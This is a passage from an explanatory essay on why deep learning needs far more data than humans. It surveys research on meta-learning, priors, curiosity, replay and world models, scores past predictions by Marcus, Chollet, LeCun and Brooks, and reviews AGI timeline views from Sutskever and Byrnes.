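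These results suggest that the single problem mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a model trained by reinforcement learning on a large set of problems. The training raised its accuracy on hard competition mathematics from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The original model recovered 90.5 per cent of that gain when it wrote its own solutions but used the trained model's choice at the roughly 4 per cent of tokens where the two models' first choices differed. Just making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent.

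Zhang and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Even if training changes only a few of the tokens a model produces, that doesn't prove the model has learned little, since a strong chess player might rescue a weaker player's game by choosing only a few moves. But the model could already solve 30 per cent of the problems at least once in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, compared with 40 per cent afterwards. A good part of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems the model could already sometimes solve.

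This fits Patel's account better than it first appears, since he too thinks that reinforcement learning works only if the model can already succeed sometimes. A tiny training set can make such a model more reliable, but a model may still need many expert examples to learn a skill that pretraining barely covers. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that models can master a field only if they already have broad knowledge of it and can get exact feedback. It claims that human reasoning is not limited in this way, which seems too strong, because people also reason badly about subjects they know little about.

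Patel's evidence is also limited, because the number of experts that companies hire, like the size of a training set, gives only an upper limit on what a skill requires. A company that expects to use a skill billions of times has good reason to keep buying examples for small gains in reliability.

The Kalamang study comes closest to showing how few examples a new skill needs. Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on about 1,200 pairs of sentences from the grammar book, and it translated into Kalamang almost as well as Gemini did with the whole book in its prompt. The small model's skill was stored in its parameters, and pretraining could not have supplied the vocabulary. It reached only a low level of skill, but training it didn't take hundreds of experts.

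### Testing a new skill fairly

A fair test would use a skill that the model could not have learned in pretraining, such as writing code in a language that researchers had invented and kept private. The researchers would first check that the model almost never succeeded, even in hundreds of attempts. Otherwise, later success might only mean that training had made an existing ability more reliable.

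The human participants should be experienced programmers, because a pretrained model has already been trained on a great deal of code. The programmers and the model would get the same manual, exercises and feedback. The researchers would record how many examples, attempts and hours of expert help each needed to reach several levels of skill, and report the model's compute separately. They would set the levels in advance, since a model might learn the basics quickly and then need far more data to become reliable.

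The test should also measure whether the skill lasts and transfers. A week later, the programmers and the model would try to solve new kinds of problem without the manual or their notes, and the researchers would check that the model hadn't lost older skills. The Kalamang translation model meets some of these conditions, but nobody measured how long a person would need to reach its level from the same 1,200 pairs. ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models on new games, but it doesn't test whether either can still play them a week later.

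## What might people have that deep learning lacks?

Researchers have proposed several abilities that could explain why people learn from so little data. A good explanation should pass a practical test. When researchers add the ability to a machine, the machine should reach the same level of performance with less data, and the saving is

data needed without the ability / data needed with it

A model needs data to learn some abilities, for example by practicing on thousands of related tasks, and a fair count of its training data includes the data used for this. The ability should also help with tasks that its designers did not have in mind.

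### Concepts made of reusable parts

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the source of the Frostbite comparison, argues that people learn by building models that explain what they see, while neural networks mostly learn to recognise patterns. Brenden Lake and his co-authors suggest that machines need core knowledge of objects and other people, an understanding of causes, the ability to learn how to learn, and concepts made of reusable parts. For example, someone who knows about wheels, motors and handlebars can understand an electric scooter after seeing one.

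Lake's team studied this with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. People who see an unfamiliar character once can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting and draw new versions of it. In 2015 the team published a program that represents each character as instructions for drawing it with a pen. Given one example, the program looks for instructions that are probable in themselves and would probably produce that image:

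P(instructions | image) is proportional to P(image | instructions) × P(instructions)

The program had learned from other alphabets which strokes and joins are common. It recognised new characters from one example about as well as people did, and better than the deep networks of the time. But its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, and that idea doesn't help much in learning what a dog looks like.

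*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* discusses a possible simpler explanation for people's quick visual learning, in which the brain makes fast adjustments on top of visual features it learned earlier. Researchers tested this idea with several image networks and simple learning rules, but people still learned faster than the strongest networks when given fewer than ten examples of a new object.

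Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on the handwriting program, still argues for models made of parts. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he describes a program that judges whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, then runs a rough physics simulation of the next few moments. Its judgments closely match people's, although it was never trained on towers. The same simulation can estimate whether bumping the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones.

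The program needs no examples of the task, so by a simple count it uses far fewer than deep learning does. But people wrote the simulator, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that people have written at least part of the code in every area where such models predict human reasoning well. A newer prototype assembles a small model for each question from remembered pieces, but it relies on a large language model that needed a vast training set. Tenenbaum expects this approach to need much less data eventually, but the results he describes show closer agreement with human judgments, not a reduced need for data.

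A network can also learn to combine parts without anyone writing programs for it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people a tiny invented language. For instance, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating the previous colour three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. After 14 examples, the participants interpreted new instructions correctly 80.7 per cent of the time.

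The researchers then gave a small standard network practice on 100,000 other invented languages, each with its own words and rules. Every language came with up to 14 examples and 10 questions, and training rewarded the network for using the examples in its input to answer the questions. With its parameters fixed, the network scored 82.4 per cent on the language that people had learned. Its score was close to people's partly because the researchers deliberately included typical human mistakes in the practice answers, at about the human rate.

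In a separate test, the network saw the word "jump" only once, by itself, and had to interpret it in new combinations. A version of the practice method cut the error rate from 99 per cent under ordinary training to 0.2 per cent, but the method failed every time on longer outputs and on several new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new task resembles the practice tasks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports the basic result, since its network also learned to combine familiar colours and animals in new ways after practice on many tasks.

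The network needed only 14 examples of the new language, but its practice languages contained up to 2.4 million examples and questions. People also had years of practice with real languages before the experiment. The experiment shows that ordinary networks can learn this human skill, but not how they could learn it from a child's experience.

### Assumptions suited to language

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a network a preference for languages with simple rules. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English has similar repetition in phrases such as "under the vase on the table in the library".

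They first wrote a program that generates random languages, most of them with simple rules. They then copied the network, trained the copy on strings from one language and tested it on other strings from that language. Finally, they adjusted the original's parameters so that the next copy would learn better, and repeated the process with a new language.

An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples to learn 56 formal languages as a Bayesian program built for such languages. A network that had first practiced on other formal languages needed almost as few examples as the program. The benefit of this practice was much smaller when the networks were trained on up to 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children.

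| Training text | Size of network | Perplexity of the ordinary network | Perplexity of the prepared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 words | Small | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| About 4.3 million words | Large | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 8.5 million words | Large | 19.75 | 19.67 |

For the large network, doubling the text from 4.3 to 8.5 million words lowered ordinary perplexity by 3.65. By that standard, the preparation helped about as much as 14 per cent more text would have at 4.3 million words, and only 1 or 2 per cent more at 8.5 million. It helped more with particular features that the invented languages shared with English. For example, the prepared network did better on sentences that stack up phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue."

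Critics dispute even the tenfold saving. Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that the 25,000 practice languages only gave the network a better starting point. A true prior would keep influencing learning, but this network began to memorise its examples when they trained it for longer. They also object that the published score covers only the 25 most common strings in each language.

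One of the languages consists of strings of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network's published score was perfect, but it correctly predicted where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could do this for any number of As.

Whether the better starting point counts as a "prior" hardly matters for sample efficiency. The scoring problem is more serious, because a score based on common strings could exaggerate how much the starting point reduces the number of examples needed. Still, Well and colleagues found that after only ten examples, each with at most four As, the network could handle strings with up to 51, so it had learned much more than the examples it saw, even if it had not learned the exact rule.

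### Choosing what to learn next

A child can choose what to look at, touch and ask about, whereas pretraining mostly feeds a network a fixed collection of text. In principle, choosing can save a lot of data. Suppose an alloy melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a learner wants to find the melting point to within one degree. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, so ten tests are enough. If it tested random temperatures, it would need about 2,000 tests on average to narrow the range as much.

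The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood gives people time to explore before they have to use their knowledge. In her experiments, children put blocks on a box that lights up for only some blocks, and work out the rule from a few trials. When the box responds only to certain combinations of blocks, young children can figure this out faster than adults, apparently because they are more willing to consider unusual rules.

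Babies are also selective about what they look at. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study in which 144 babies watched animated animals, usually the same ones but occasionally a new one. They looked longer at the new animals, as a mathematical model of efficient exploration predicted. The study shows that babies seek information, but it doesn't show how much less they would learn if somebody else controlled what they saw.

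In some settings, machines benefit from choosing their experiences. EMPA's deliberate exploration was essential in some games, and BabyLM entrants had some success concentrating on passages the model predicted badly. The savings are unlikely to be as large for language as for the melting point, because a learner first needs a good idea of which question would be informative. A baby also has little control over what adults talk about.

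### Learning from a teacher's choices

People can learn from what a teacher leaves out. In 2011 Elizabeth Bonawitz, Laura Schulz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. Some children saw an adult deliberately demonstrate that it squeaked, while others saw the adult set off the squeak as if by accident. The children who saw the deliberate demonstration explored less and found fewer of the other functions.

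Their reasoning makes sense if a teacher usually shows everything that matters. Suppose a child starts with even odds that the toy has one function or several. Suppose also that a teacher always demonstrates the function of a one-function toy, but stops after one function of a more complex toy only a tenth of the time. After one demonstration, the probability that the toy has just one function is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. If the toy squeaks by accident, the child has much less reason to change the odds. One example from a teacher can replace a lot of exploration, but the child learns the wrong thing if the teacher was careless.

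The BabyLM contest is a weak test of this idea. Its teachers brought only modest gains, but they corrected or graded what a student had written. None of them chose examples expecting the student to work out why they had chosen them, which is the skill Bonawitz studied.

### Replay and planning

A learner with a model of its environment can practise in imagination or go over old experiences. Neuroscientists have found signs of both in rats. As a rat runs along a track, certain cells in its hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, fire at particular places. When it rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order, but much faster. Similar sequences sometimes represent places the rat is about to visit. Rats learn mazes more slowly when researchers interrupt these fast sequences.

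Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, tested replay on a network learning from the speech around a single child. They recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day, for up to 990 days. The network started from random parameters and processed the speech in the order the child heard it. One part learned to divide the sound into short units, and another learned to predict the next unit. After each day of speech, the network also replayed samples of earlier speech, mostly from recent days.

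The network needed more than one pass through each day's speech, and it still struggled with five. With 25 to 30 passes, it learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 words in two years, at about the same pace as the child. The researchers repeated the experiment with seven other children. On average, each network reached vocabulary milestones within about 22 days of the child whose speech it had processed.

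The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and the match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers adjusted the amount of replay and two other settings to fit each child, and they replaced the noisy recordings with clean artificial speech. They also counted a word as learned when the network had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times, whereas parents reported which words their child understood, so the network might not have learned any of the meanings. Even so, the experiment suggests that an ordinary network can learn word forms from the amount of speech a child hears if it replays that speech often enough.

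It isn't clear that a child could replay that much speech. By the end of the experiment, a day contained about eight hours of speech, so 24 replays would take 192 hours at normal speed. A child's brain would have to run them 16 times as fast to fit them into twelve hours of sleep. Byrnes doubts that people run unconscious simulations vastly faster than real life. If he is right, children must get more from each exposure than this network does.

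His own explanation is that the brain uses an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning. He also lists other differences from language models: the brain learns continuously, its local circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer, and in his view people never learn purely by imitation the way models do in pretraining. These differences make it plausible that the brain's method is better, but they don't show which of them reduces the amount of data needed.

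World models have produced some of the largest reductions in the data machines need, including Dreamer 4's in Minecraft. But people may plan more flexibly than Dreamer or EfficientZero. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people plan in steps of different lengths, such as "take the train" or "lift the cup", while most machine world models predict one small action at a time. Planning in longer steps would let a learner explore distant consequences with much less calculation, and perhaps with less practice.

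### Inborn rewards

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has proposed that people owe their efficient learning more to a rich set of rewards supplied by the genome than to the brain's learning algorithm. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval all affect what a child pays attention to and practises. Pretraining, by contrast, has only one simple goal, next-token prediction.

Curiosity is the best-tested example. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so an agent that learns only from points gets almost no guidance. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recounts that agents with an extra reward for reaching new situations went on to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. But these agents, like the curious agent in the disguised-game experiment, needed far more play than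 a person would.

According to the same essay, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and attributes most of it to the undiscovered learning method. The evidence so far supports him, since adding curiosity has not brought machines close to human efficiency. But researchers have tested only a few simple rewards. A reward that drew an infant's attention to faces and voices might save more data than a general reward for novelty, but it would be harder to design.

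### A combination of advantages

Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing language*, bring several of these ideas together in a framework for explaining how children acquire language. ScienceBlog lists its four parts:

- children extract patterns from individual experiences and build them into more general structures;
- they combine speech with sight, touch and movement;
- they seek out informative experiences;
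- their learning changes as their bodies, thinking and social skills develop.

*Brains over Bots* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, argues that children learn faster than AI because of how they learn, rather than how much information they receive. For instance, a crawling baby can reach a toy, which gives an adult a reason to name it.

The framework is a guide for building theories, so it doesn't predict how much less data a learner would need. BabyLM entrants have tried simple versions of several of its parts (easy-to-hard training, images and feedback), and the benefits were small or inconsistent. Rowland's team could reply that the parts help only when they work together, which no experiment has fully tested. *Modelling constructivist language acquisition through syntactico-semantic pattern finding* describes a program that builds up grammar from sentences paired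 with their meanings, whereas a child has to work out what the speaker meant.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Best result in a machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts made of reusable parts | Errors on new uses of a word fell from 99% to 0.2% | Failed on new sentence structures |
| Assumptions suited to language | Nearly tenfold saving on artificial languages | A saving of 14% or less for a large network on English |
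| Choosing one's own data | Some games became solvable | No clear measurement for language |
| Learning from a teacher | Better storytelling | Lower overall scores than learning from text alone |
| World models and replay | A better Minecraft agent with a hundredth of the data | The agents differed in other ways too |
| Inborn rewards | Human-level scores in games with rare rewards | Far more practice than people need |

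World models do best on the test, followed by suitable assumptions. The data savings were measured on different tasks, so multiplying them together would be meaningless. Nobody has yet built several of these abilities into one network, trained it on as much experience as a child gets, and removed the abilities one at a time to see how much data each one saves.

The brain might also have a better rule for changing its connections. Deep learning uses backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed. The brain almost certainly uses a different rule. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the known alternatives, which researchers designed to work within the limits of living cells, perform no better than backpropagation on large tasks and often worse. The brain could still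 use a better rule that researchers haven't discovered.

The evidence favours several ingredients over one. Most of the gains in the table came from giving standard neural networks different practice tasks, goals or opportunities to reuse their experience. None of the six candidates clearly lies outside deep learning, although some of the most efficient programs, such as the one for handwriting, relied on structure that people wrote by hand. An undiscovered method, as Byrnes proposes, remains possible because no combination of known methods has matched human efficiency across a wide range of tasks.

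## How have earlier predictions based on the gap fared?

Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack something that people have. Some of their claims were specific enough to check, as were many of the optimists' promises, especially about self-driving cars. Checking both shows how useful the data gap has been for predicting what machines would do next.

### From past tenses to Atari

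The psychologist Gary Marcus is the best known of these critics. His *Deep Learning* (2018) cites a 1988 paper in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could properly represent structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. In the same year, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticised a network that had learned to form English past tenses. The network turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder", mistakes that children rarely if ever make.

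In 1997, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, and then tested them on odd ones. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they turned 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so nothing in training had taught the networks to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that networks could fill in the spaces between their training examples but could not go beyond them. People can, and in 1999 he and his colleagues reported that seven-month-old babies learned abstract patterns from two minutes of made-up words.

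Gary Marcus remained sceptical of deep learning despite its successes in the 2010s. In 2012, the year of AlexNet, he wrote that it would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling". DeepMind's DQN program then reached or beat expert scores in many Atari games, but researchers at the company Vicarious found that a successor to DQN failed at Breakout if they moved the paddle to a different height. Another team tested 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text. Adding misleading sentences to the passages cut average accuracy from 75 to 36 per cent.

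### What Marcus and Chollet claimed

Marcus's 2018 paper listed ten challenges for deep learning, beginning with its need for data. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can say at once whether they have a schmister, but he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a definition in words.

Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the systems of the time. He made a stronger claim about common-sense questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He thought such questions lay essentially outside deep learning's scope and showed a need for entirely different tools alongside it. His main suggestion was a hybrid in which networks handle perception and symbolic programs handle abstract rules. A symbolic rule such as f = ma works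 for any numbers, including ones nobody has tried before.

He also considered training networks to predict missing parts of unlabelled data, such as the next frame of a video. He expected that these networks would still need a lot of data, and he didn't think the approach would bring them closer to open-ended inference. Language models are pretrained in much the same way, but on text. They certainly need a lot of data, but his doubt about inference now looks mistaken.

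François Chollet had made a bolder claim in May 2017, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the blog of Keras, the neural-network software he created. He argued that programming, scientific reasoning and long-term planning were out of reach for deep learning "no matter how much data you throw at them". Even with millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, he wrote, a developer could not train a network to produce the code from a description. He argued that each layer of a network applies a smooth transformation to its input, that most programs can't be expressed as a chain of such transformations, and that a network needs examples spread densely over all the cases it will have to handle. He thought more layers and more data would help only superficially. In a companion post, *The future of deep learning*, he expected researchers to combine deep learning with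 program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples.

### Cats, teenagers and cars

Yann LeCun used the gap to argue for a different kind of deep learning. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a car could not learn to drive properly even from millions of hours of simulated practice. He gave this need for examples and trials as the reason there were no self-driving cars. On the same podcast in 2024, he said that machines also couldn't learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can learn to do.

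His other favourite comparison is with a cat. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes his calculation that a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in total. That was about the number of parameters in the largest language models of the time. He inferred that the models were missing something conceptually big, since they were as large as a cat's brain but not as smart. The linguist Mark Liberman doubts that connections and parameters are comparable, and adds that cats can't summarise the news. Nobody can score the comparison as a prediction, because "as smart as a cat" doesn't name a task.

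The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made claims that are much easier to score. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and he counts all eighteen as failures.

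For a while the sceptics seemed to have been entirely right. Cruise, owned by General Motors, suspended its driverless taxis in late 2023 after one of them dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". It also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, might come soon. Two years later he called the current hype the craziest he had seen in fifty years.

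Waymo kept growing, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By September it was open to the public in 14 American cities, Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, though nearly half the miles had no passenger on board (*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

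Brooks objects that these cars aren't fully driverless, because remote staff can help them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Some cars stopped and sent requests for a person to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need help in normal service. The objection matters more for whether the business can make money than for whether a machine can drive, since the remote worker gives occasional advice and the car does the steering and braking.

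### Claims and outcomes

The table applies the same rule to predictions by critics and optimists. A car counts as driverless if nobody inside can take over, even if it sometimes gets remote advice. The robot results go up to January 2026.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Made by | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Deep learning works best with thousands to billions of examples | Marcus, 2018 | Still true of training, though a prompt can now teach with a few | Holds for training |
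| Gap | It can't learn an idea from a definition in words | Marcus, 2018 | Language models can apply a definition given in a prompt | True then, now out of date |
| Gap | Machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as teenagers do | LeCun, 2022 | No known system does | Holds |
| Task | No amount of data will teach a network to write software from a description | Chollet, 2017 | Coding assistants do this | Wrong |
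| Task | Everyday physical questions call for other tools as well | Marcus, 2018 | Chatbots answer his examples | Wrong for his examples |
| Task | More layers and data will help only superficially with new situations | Chollet, 2017 | Larger models made little progress on ARC for five years, then models trained to reason at length did | Right about size alone |
| Task | Going beyond the training examples calls for symbolic methods too | Marcus, 2018 | Language models learn some new rules without them, though many also run code | Too strong |
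| Task | No driverless taxis with a free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Brooks, 2018 | Waymo offered this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Wrong by eight years |
| Task | No such service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Brooks, 2018 | 14 cities by September 2026 | Not yet due, looks right |
| Task | No laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home before 2026 | Brooks, 2018 | None shown | Right |
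| Task | No laboratory robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door before 2025 | Brooks, 2018 | None shown | Right |
| Task | Self-driving cars by various dates up to 2025 | Executives, by 2017 | None of 18 came true on Brooks's stricter rule | Wrong |
| Task | Tesla robotaxis in six more cities by the end of 2025 | Tesla's chief executive, 2025 | None | Wrong |
| Task | Waymo in five more named cities during 2026 | Waymo, 2025 | Open in all five by March | Right |
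| Task | AI can automate most mental tasks that take under a second, now or soon | Andrew Ng, 2016 | Largely true for text, speech and images, less so for handling objects | Too vague to score |
| General AI | Something beyond deep learning will be the next big thing, between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks, 2018 | Language models, which are deep learning | Not yet fulfilled |
| General AI | Scaling up language models will not be enough for human-level AI | LeCun, about 2025 | No agreed arrival to judge by | Can't be scored |

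Brooks marks his prediction about the next big thing as correct because language models took off in 2023, but he also explains that they use the same kind of network as earlier deep learning, with many more layers. He gives his 2032 taxi prediction a mixed mark because of the remote staff. His forecast would hold if taxis with remote staff didn't count, but the executives' promises for 2018 or 2020 were late even if Waymo counts.

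The form of a prediction also affects how well it scores. A prediction that something will happen by 2020 is wrong if it happens a year late, but a prediction that it won't happen before 2032 is correct even if it never happens. Cautious predictions will therefore usually score better than predictions with a deadline, even if the forecasters misjudged the date by the same amount.

### Which kinds of claim held up?

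Descriptions of the gap have held up best. Deep learning still needs far more examples than people do for most skills, as critics have said for forty years. But descriptions can also go out of date. For example, GPT-6 Astra could learn the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people.

Predictions that deep learning would remain unable to do a particular task failed where developers had plenty of text or code to train on, but they have mostly held for manual work. The results of four tests of progress that Marcus proposed in 2018 follow the same pattern. Current models can answer school science questions and open-ended questions about a text, and can work out some unfamiliar games. The fourth test was for a robot to put up a tent or build an IKEA shelf from instructions. Brooks reports that makers of humanoid robots have yet to demonstrate any practical work, and that their plans for home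 robots all rely on a person operating them remotely.

Driving falls between the two. The optimists' predictions were years too early and Brooks's was eight years too late, which suggests that needing a lot of data can delay a skill without preventing it. LeCun was right in 2022 that machines couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours, and they still can't, but his inference was bad because a company that could collect data for years didn't need them to. Chollet similarly wrote in his post that a network steering a pedestrian through traffic would have to relearn most of what it knew in a new city. Waymo's cars are a different case, and the company sends human drivers into new areas first, but it could hardly have opened in nine more cities in about nine months if it had needed to start almost from the beginning in each.

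Brooks's successful predictions also support the argument from inefficiency less than they seem to. He says he bases his dates on decades of watching how fast research ideas and new products spread. He attributes slow progress on dexterous hands to the wrong kind of data, the wrong learning goal and a lack of suitable hardware, so a more efficient learner might not have sped it up.

Claims about general AI can't yet be judged right or wrong. In Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. He gives no date, and developers now do much more than scale up models, so almost any outcome would be consistent with his claim. The critics' record on specific tasks is a reason to be careful with their broader conclusion but doesn't refute it.

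### Did later systems succeed in the wrong way?

Critics can reply that developers simply trained their models on more cases. Copying 15 would not have been impressive if Marcus's network had also been trained on odd numbers. Trillions of words of training text probably include something close to most questions about everyday objects, and Marcus and a colleague had published the carrot question in 2015.

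Whether this defence works depends on how the claim was worded. Marcus allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, so he can consistently say that developers came closer to that condition than he expected. Chollet can't use the same defence for programming, because he said that no amount of data would be enough. In both cases the defence supports the description of how networks learn, and it helps to explain why robots, which have much less data, have progressed more slowly. But anyone who relied on these papers would have badly underestimated what machines could do by 2026.

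Another reply is that the newer systems added search and tools, much as the critics had recommended. This is partly right, since a model that writes a program, runs it and corrects the errors is a kind of hybrid, similar to the combination Chollet expected. EMPA, the efficient game-playing agent, also wrote its rules as short programs. However, Chollet thought a trained network could not learn to write programs. A small image network also solved more than half of his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without program search. Hybrids have proved useful, but the stronger claim that nothing else would work has not held up.

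LeCun has narrowed his claim. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he accepts that language models work very well in two domains where, he says, reasoning consists largely of manipulating symbols. For everyday matters that need common sense and planning, he says, they are "never going to get there". His narrower claim fits the slow progress of household robots, but it also concedes much of what earlier critics denied, because in 2017 Chollet had put all reasoning out of reach. Loading a dishwasher remains a fair test of the narrower claim. If a robot controlled mainly by a language model could clear an unfamiliar table and load the machine after one demonstration, LeCun would be wrong about planning as well.

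## If something is missing, how far away is general AI?

If deep learning lacks something that people have, the distance to general AI depends on how long it will take to find the missing part and turn it into a working system. The size of the data gap is weak evidence about either, because a huge gap could come from missing one simple idea. People who agree that something is missing therefore disagree widely about when general AI will arrive.

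### Six problems or one?

Bouchard thinks AGI is far off because nobody knows how to close the gap. The problems listed in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* include data efficiency, hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for learning within a single task.

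How far away general AI is depends heavily on how many of the problems are separate. If each of the six had an even chance of being solved within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of solving all six would be 1 in 64. If they were all symptoms of one weakness, the chance would be 1 in 2.

LeCun agrees with Bouchard about the problem but gives no date. The Next Web reports that, at a conference in Paris, he cited the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive anywhere as proof that language models don't understand the physical world. But he has founded a company, AMI, to develop his own solution, so he evidently thinks someone knows where to look for one.

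### Sutskever's better way of learning

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

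He considers evolution as an explanation. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit a great deal that helps with both. But mathematics and programming are recent, and people learn those well too. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a student of mathematics also draws on inherited abilities and years of earlier learning.

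Part of the answer may be what researchers call a value function, an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece or a learner driver who makes a bad turn knows at once that something went wrong, whereas the simplest reinforcement learning gives a model no feedback until the end. Sutskever expects value functions to speed up training, but says anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly. He has ideas about the more fundamental difference between human and machine learning but declined to describe them, saying people in the field don't discuss every idea freely.

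He expects current methods to improve for a while and then stall, even if they earn companies enormous revenue. He thinks a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, or between late 2030 and late 2045. If every year in that range were equally likely, the chance of such a system by the end of 2032 would be about 14 per cent. Bouchard agrees that models generalise badly but puts the chance of AGI by then below 0.1 per cent, less than a hundredth of that figure.

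### Brain in a box in a basement

Byrnes thinks the missing ingredient makes the future more dangerous. In *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), he argues that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because people can, and he believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found.

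His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and they changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet this same design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant. To train a language model for the job, developers would probably collect emails and files from many successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't need either. A machine with the brain's way of learning would pick up the job by doing it, so its developers wouldn't have to spend years collecting data for each new skill. Byrnes therefore expects a short time between the discovery of how to build such a machine and superhuman AI, with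 little warning for everyone else.

An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a powerful method, given how much money it would make. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. People took decades to put wheels on suitcases, and nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that a simple idea could still be undiscovered, but they equally show that finding it could take a long time. Byrnes tends to say that general AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

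Commenters on the essay disagree about whether even that is too soon. One argues that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without success, so anyone who doubts language models should feel relieved. Another points out that researchers could not afford realistic experiments until recently. By this commenter's rough estimate, a human lifetime of thinking takes 3 × 10²³ calculations, which now cost about $200,000 and may cost $30,000 in five years. The commenter thinks this alone would justify at most about a 25 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years, but that progress in language models raises that chance.

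### Would a gaming card be enough?

Byrnes's most unusual claim is that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. The claim depends on how much the brain stores and calculates.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. One of his critics assumes that each synapse needs a byte, which comes to 100 terabytes, or 8,000 times as much.

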